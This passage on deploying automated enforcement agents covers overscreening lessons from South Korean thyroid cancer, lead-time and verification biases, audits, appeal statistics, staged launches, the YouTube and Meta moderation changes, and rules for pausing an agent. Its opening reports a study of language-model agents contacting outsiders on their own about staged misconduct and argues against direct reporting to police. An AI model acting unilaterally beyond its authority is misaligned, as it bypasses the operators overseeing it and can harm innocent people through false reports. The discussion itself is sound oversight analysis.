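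In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) placed agents in various staged cases of misconduct. Some model families contacted outsiders much more often than others. Agents reported much more often when the prompt encouraged them to act morally. They reported less often when the task was more complicated, or when they had more tools and a detailed workflow. None of these changes affects how likely the suspect is to be guilty. An operator could therefore change its agent's reporting threshold by accident when rewriting a prompt for another purpose.

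These tests used models from 2025 and mostly concerned wrongdoing by organisations, so the rates are a poor guide to how a current chatbot would treat a violent user. An operator testing its own model should include harmless cases that look alarming.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could in principle be right, once a model has exhausted other options. But for now it asks Claude to "basically rule out" doing so. Anthropic gives three reasons: the model's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. Claude may still raise concerns, refuse to help, or use a reporting channel that an authorised person has approved. The restriction applies to the model's own actions, so it doesn't conflict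 with Anthropic's staff reporting the woman in Florida.

The argument for letting a model report directly to the police is strongest when there is little time. If a user writes that he is outside a school with a gun, waiting until Monday for a reviewer would be indefensible. But a company with hundreds of millions of users can afford to keep reviewers on duty day and night, and alerting them first would delay a report by only minutes. In that time, a reviewer could read earlier conversations and check whether the account shows signs of having been hacked. Without that check, a prankster could send armed police to someone's home by typing a threat into that person's account.

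Another argument, suggested by the allegations against OpenAI, is that a model could report what managers would rather keep quiet. If investigators did recommend a referral and executives blocked it, a model that reported directly to the police would have bypassed the executives. Giving investigators a protected right to go to the police would solve the same problem more safely, because they can question the evidence and explain their decision afterwards, and they don't make the same mistake in thousands of conversations at once.

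## Piloting, monitoring and withdrawing an agent's authority

From the first day, an operator can count the violations its agent finds. It takes much longer to learn whether the agent has made anyone better off, and the count can keep rising even if it hasn't. The clearest medical example is thyroid cancer in South Korea.

### Fifteen times as many cancers

South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It didn't cover the thyroid, but many clinics already had ultrasound machines and sold a thyroid scan as an extra for $30 to $50. H. Gilbert Welch, who co-wrote an analysis of the episode, explains in The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses rose fifteenfold over about two decades while the death rate stayed roughly flat. Nearly all the patients had treatment. About two-thirds had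 radical surgery and need replacement hormones for life. Among more than 15,000 patients who had surgery, 11% were left with underactive parathyroid glands, which control calcium, and 2% with paralysed vocal cords.

A flat death rate could hide a benefit if dangerous cancers had become more common over the same period, so the years after screening became less popular are a useful check. In 2014 eight Korean doctors publicly blamed ultrasound scans for the rise in diagnoses, and thyroid operations fell by 35% in the next year, according to Literary Hub's *How Overdiagnosing Can Go Terribly Wrong*. Diagnoses dropped from 115.0 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 63.5 in 2015, and *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found no matching change in deaths. Three years is a short time for a slow-growing cancer, but later studies found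 that deaths kept declining into the late 2010s.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* that deaths per patient followed a very different course. The rate fell from 1.94 per 1,000 patient-years for people diagnosed in 2005 to 0.76 for those diagnosed in 2013, then rose to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. Adding thousands of harmless cancers to the total would lower the rate even if treatment achieved nothing, so the fall does not by itself show that early treatment worked.

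The same arithmetic explains part of the later rise in deaths per patient. Diagnoses fell by 45% in this study, which would raise deaths per patient by a factor of about 1.8 if the number of dangerous cancers hadn't changed. They actually rose by a factor of about 3.6. Shorter follow-up may account for some of the difference, because people with advanced cancer tend to die soon after diagnosis. Kim and colleagues also suggest that doctors may now overlook some dangerous cancers, which would be a harm of cutting back.

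A fraud team that starts counting minor breaches will likewise see its average loss per detected case fall. Total losses per 1,000 customers are a better measure, as long as they cover customers the agent never flagged.

### Cases that flatter early detection

Lead-time bias occurs when the time until a bad outcome looks longer only because it is measured from an earlier detection. This is why, of the twins with the same cancer, the one diagnosed earlier seemed to survive longer.

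Suppose thieves empty a stolen account 40 days after they get the password. The fraud team used to flag these accounts on day 30, and a new agent flags them on day 5. If nobody acts on either flag, the money still disappears on day 40, but the share of flagged accounts that thieves empty within 30 days of the flag falls from 100% to zero. An operator can avoid mistaking this drop for an improvement by counting from a date the agent can't move, such as the last password change.

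Periodic screening finds more slow-growing disease than fast-growing disease because slow-growing disease stays detectable for longer. This is called length bias, and an agent that checks each account once a month has it too. Out of 300 thefts in which the thief empties the account within a day and 300 out-of-date addresses that stay on file for two months, the agent would catch about 10 of the thefts in time and find all the addresses. The cases it finds would therefore cause far smaller losses than the ones customers report, and the operator might wrongly credit early detection for the difference.

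Both biases disappear if the operator randomly assigns customers to two groups, uses the agent on only one, and compares total losses in each.

### Finding what the agent missed

Verification bias occurs when a test's result determines who gets the definitive check. Doctors rarely do a biopsy after a clear scan, and fraud teams rarely investigate accounts that the software cleared. On the payment platform, investigators find 900 frauds among the marked accounts. If complaints reveal 8 more among the cleared ones, the platform knows of 908 frauds and calculates a sensitivity of 99%. But another 92 frauds among the cleared accounts remain undiscovered, so the true sensitivity is 90%. Retraining can perpetuate the problem, because a model trained on records that list those 92 accounts as honest will probably keep clearing similar accounts.

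Screening programmes can count interval cancers, as the MASAI trial did, because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually. Missed benefit fraud, however, may never be discovered. The remedy is an audit in which investigators fully examine a random sample of the cases the agent left alone.

Suppose an agent checks 200,000 benefit claims and flags 5,000, and investigators confirm 3,000 of those as violations. Auditors then examine 2,000 of the other 195,000 claims and find 20 violations, 4 of them serious.

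| | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Violations the agent missed | 1,950 | 1,200 to 3,000 |
| Serious violations the agent missed | 390 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Agent's sensitivity | 61% | 50% to 72% |

The agency first learns of any misses from the audit, which also helps it decide how to respond. If most of the missed violations are minor and will correct themselves, a lower threshold would mainly add needless enforcement.

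Large platforms already run audits like this. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube draws a random sample of views and asks reviewers which of the videos break its rules. Sampling views gives more weight to popular videos, so it measures how much harmful material people see. It would be a poor way to look for threats against one person, because such threats may do serious harm after only ten views.

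A second audit can cover the cases where the agent did act. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company samples posts it has removed from Facebook and Instagram and has people judge them again, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements. The resulting estimate of wrong removals doesn't depend on complaints.

### Why successful appeals are a poor measure of error

Operators often treat a small number of successful appeals as proof of accuracy. The table compares video removals on YouTube with refusals to approve care in advance by Medicare Advantage plans, the private health plans for older Americans. The YouTube figures come from Tubefilter (2020), TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Google's *Transparency Report*. The insurance figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million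 Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, except those for nursing facilities, which come from PALTmed's (2026) summary of a government inspector's report.

| Decisions | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals as a share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube removals, late 2019 | 1.9% | 22% | 0.4% |
| YouTube removals, April to June 2020 | 2.9% | 50% | 1.4% |
| YouTube removals, probably late 2024 | 5.1% | 15% | 0.8% |
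| Insurers' refusals, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% | 9% |
| Insurers' refusals of nursing facility stays, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |

About 9% of the insurers' refusals in 2024 were wrong if everyone who didn't appeal had received the right decision, and 81% were wrong if those people were wrongly refused as often as the ones who appealed. We can't tell from appeals where the true rate falls between these figures. Michigan later reversed most of its unappealed fraud findings, which shows that the lack of an appeal can be very weak evidence that a decision was right.

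The success rate of appeals is ambiguous too. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that a successful appeal may mean that the insurer should have approved the request initially, or that the doctor supplied a missing document later. Medicare Advantage plans must send every refusal they uphold to an independent reviewer, which may make them more willing to reverse refusals themselves. Appeals Centre Europe, which rules on disputes between users and social media platforms, overturned more than three-quarters of the platforms' decisions. But TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* notes that users won some of these cases by default because the platform never sent the content.

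Appeals are still worth studying, because each successful one identifies a particular mistake and a sudden rise can reveal a fault. An operator that makes appealing easier should expect more successful appeals and shouldn't treat the increase as evidence that accuracy has declined.

### Launching in stages

An agent can start by running silently for a few months, recording what it would have done while caseworkers carry on as before without seeing its scores. The operator then compares the agent's choices with the caseworkers' decisions and with a random audit. A silent run still searches everyone, so the operator needs to justify the search beforehand, and should restrict access to the scores and delete them afterwards. The operator also needs a rule for emergencies, since staff who learned of a theft in progress could hardly ignore it.

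In the next stage, the agent only flags cases for review. The operator uses the reviewers' decisions, checked against cases with known answers, to test whether about 90% of the cases the agent scores at 90% are violations. The operator also learns how many flags its reviewers can handle. It can't learn that from a silent run, or find out how customers and fraudsters will respond once the agent's findings have consequences.

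If the evidence supports it, the agent can then act alone on a small, capped number of cases, using only sanctions that the operator can quickly undo. The cap limits the harm from unforeseen faults. If a failed data import made every account look fraudulent overnight, an agent with no cap could suspend every customer before staff noticed the next morning, while an agent limited to 20 suspensions a day would wrongly suspend about 20.

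At this stage, the operator should randomly send half of the eligible cases to reviewers and let the agent decide the rest. For minor violations, it can also take no action in a randomly chosen group of cases. Suppose an agency finds 2,000 claimants who are late in reporting a change of income. It stops payments to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and does nothing about the other 1,000 for eight weeks. By the end, 760 of the first group and 700 of the second have corrected their records. Without the second group, the agency would credit the sanction with all 760 corrections. Stopping 1,000 people's payments produced only about 60 additional corrections, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 100.

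Leaving people untreated is acceptable here because the sums are small and the agency can recover them. A bank would be wrong to let thieves empty accounts for the sake of a comparison, but it could compare two ways of stopping them, such as a one-day hold and an immediate phone call.

A pilot's results apply only to the system the operator tested, which is why HMRC's pilot was a poor guide to its child benefit rollout.

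### What 3,000 correct decisions prove

A successful pilot can make an agent look safer than the evidence justifies. If an agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

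This is the rule of three, the rule of thumb that also applies to a sample containing no fraud. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If an agent makes 3,000 decisions without an error, the operator can conclude only that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the agent then makes a million decisions a year, it could still wrong about 1,000 people annually. A single error in the 3,000 raises the limit to about 1 in 630, and the operator would then need about 4,700 decisions in total, with no further errors, to get back to 1 in 1,000.

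Investigators need to check all 3,000 decisions, because some errors may never lead to a complaint. The sample must also resemble the cases the agent will handle later. If only 100 of the decisions concerned self-employed people, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 3%.

### YouTube removes more videos without review

In 2020 YouTube let software remove more videos without human review. Normally its software flags suspect videos and people decide whether to remove them, clearing millions each quarter. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that when the pandemic kept many reviewers at home, the company chose to remove more videos and accept more mistakes rather than limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could check. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled.

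Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, more than twice as many as in the previous quarter. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and reinstatements roughly quadrupled to 161,000. YouTube had prepared by assigning more staff to appeals. It also generally didn't issue strikes, which can cost a user their channel, for videos no person had reviewed.

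The benefit is much harder to see. Videos that broke the rules received 0.17% to 0.20% of views in the quarter before the change and 0.18% to 0.21% in the quarter after it. Perhaps people uploaded more harmful videos during lockdown, and the share would have risen further without the change. The measure also counts a view of a mild violation the same as a view of a terrorist video. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell what the additional removals achieved. YouTube could have created one by keeping the old cut-off for a random share of uploads in its less dangerous categories.

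The share had fallen to between 0.08% and 0.09% by the last quarter of 2024. Google's *Transparency Center* reports that YouTube removed 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, but a count of removals can't show how many were mistakes.

### Meta requires more confidence

In January 2025, Meta moved in the opposite direction. It limited its automated searches to illegal content and severe violations, and waited for a user's report before acting on milder ones. It also required more confidence before removing content. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that "we're going to catch less bad stuff", as quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation*.

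Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes before the company raised its thresholds, added layers of review in some cases, and switched off automated systems that made too many errors. Mistakes in the United States fell by half within a quarter and by more than 75% by the middle of the year, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

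The digital rights group SMEX objects that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it looked for fewer violations. Meta's later figures support this. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the share of correct removals at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026, so the share of wrong removals has fallen from between 10% and 20% to 8% or 9%. That is a much smaller improvement than 75%, unless the earlier figure was near the top of its range. The comparison is rough because the 75% covers only the United States. Still, removing less content spares innocent people as surely as removing it more accurately does, provided that the violations left up do little harm.

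Most kinds of harmful content changed little on Meta's platforms. The main exception on Facebook was violent and graphic content.

| Period | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06% to 0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19% to 0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
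| October to December 2025 | 0.15% to 0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20% to 0.21% | Events in the world |

The share has roughly tripled, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the increase is real. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that the company changed how reviewers label the samples, so figures from before and after that quarter aren't comparable. Rule changes have a similar effect. A stricter gambling policy in early 2025 slightly raised YouTube's measured rate of violations, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. An operator that changes its definitions should relabel some old samples under the new definitions so it can still compare the two periods.

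Meta also plans to use AI to help measure how much harmful content remains. This would allow larger samples, but if the measuring model has the same blind spots as the enforcing one, the audit will miss the same violations. People should continue to label some of the sample independently.

### When to withdraw authority

The operator should write its stopping rules before launch, when nobody yet has savings or detection figures to defend.

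| Trigger | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate changes | Random audits find violations much more or less often | Flag only, until the operator has recalibrated the scores |
| The data, model or prompt changes | A software update, missing records, or a jump in high scores | Flag only, after another silent run |
| Results are worse in one group | Audits find more wrong sanctions in that group | Flag only for that group |
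| A review backlog builds up | Flags or appeals wait longer than the promised time | Stop new sanctions and send reviewers only urgent flags |
| A wrong sanction does severe harm, or a fault has no known cause | One confirmed case | Full stop |

Even a modest change in the base rate matters near the upper threshold. If fraud becomes half as common and the evidence stays the same, a case that the agent scores at 98% has about a 96% chance of being fraudulent, so about twice as many of the people it suspends at that score will be innocent.

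A backlog needs a different response because flagging more cases would only lengthen the queue. YouTube lost reviewers in 2020 and gave its software more authority, the opposite of the recommendation in the table. Giving software more authority can be justified if the content is dangerous and the sanction is mild and easy to reverse, but it would be indefensible for an agency that stops people's benefits.

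Quarterly averages are too slow to catch a sudden fault. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug that more than doubled wrong removals for a very brief period in late 2025. Suppose that 9% of an agent's sanctions are normally wrong and investigators recheck a random 200 of them every day. They will find about 18 mistakes on an average day. If the operator pauses the agent whenever investigators find 30 or more, the operator will have a nearly 90% chance of catching a doubled error rate on the first day and will pause the agent needlessly only once or twice a year.

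Comparisons between groups also produce false warnings. An operator that tests 20 groups each month at the usual 95% confidence level should expect about one warning a month even if nothing is wrong. When a group triggers a warning, the operator can return its cases to human review while investigators check a larger sample. The extra work is small compared with the benefit of finding a real fault early.

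### Who can stop the agent

Reviewers and appeal staff should be able to pause the agent without asking a manager, because they will often see a fault first. A mistaken pause usually does little harm if reviewers handle cases for a day and short holds on suspicious transfers continue. Some triggers, such as reaching the daily limit of 30 mistakes, can pause the agent automatically.

Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it. The decision should rest with a senior person who can refuse the fraud team and whose pay and targets don't depend on the agent's savings or detections. Before agreeing, that person should know the cause of the fault and see the results of a new silent run. The operator should also recheck every sanction the agent imposed while the fault was present, and reverse the wrong ones without waiting for appeals.

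No official in South Korea could withdraw thyroid scans, because the national screening programme had never included them. It took a public letter from eight doctors to bring the number of thyroid operations down. Similarly, a check that a fraud team informally adds to an existing agent may have nobody with the authority to withdraw it. The operator therefore needs a list of every check the agent runs, with the name of the person who can switch it off.
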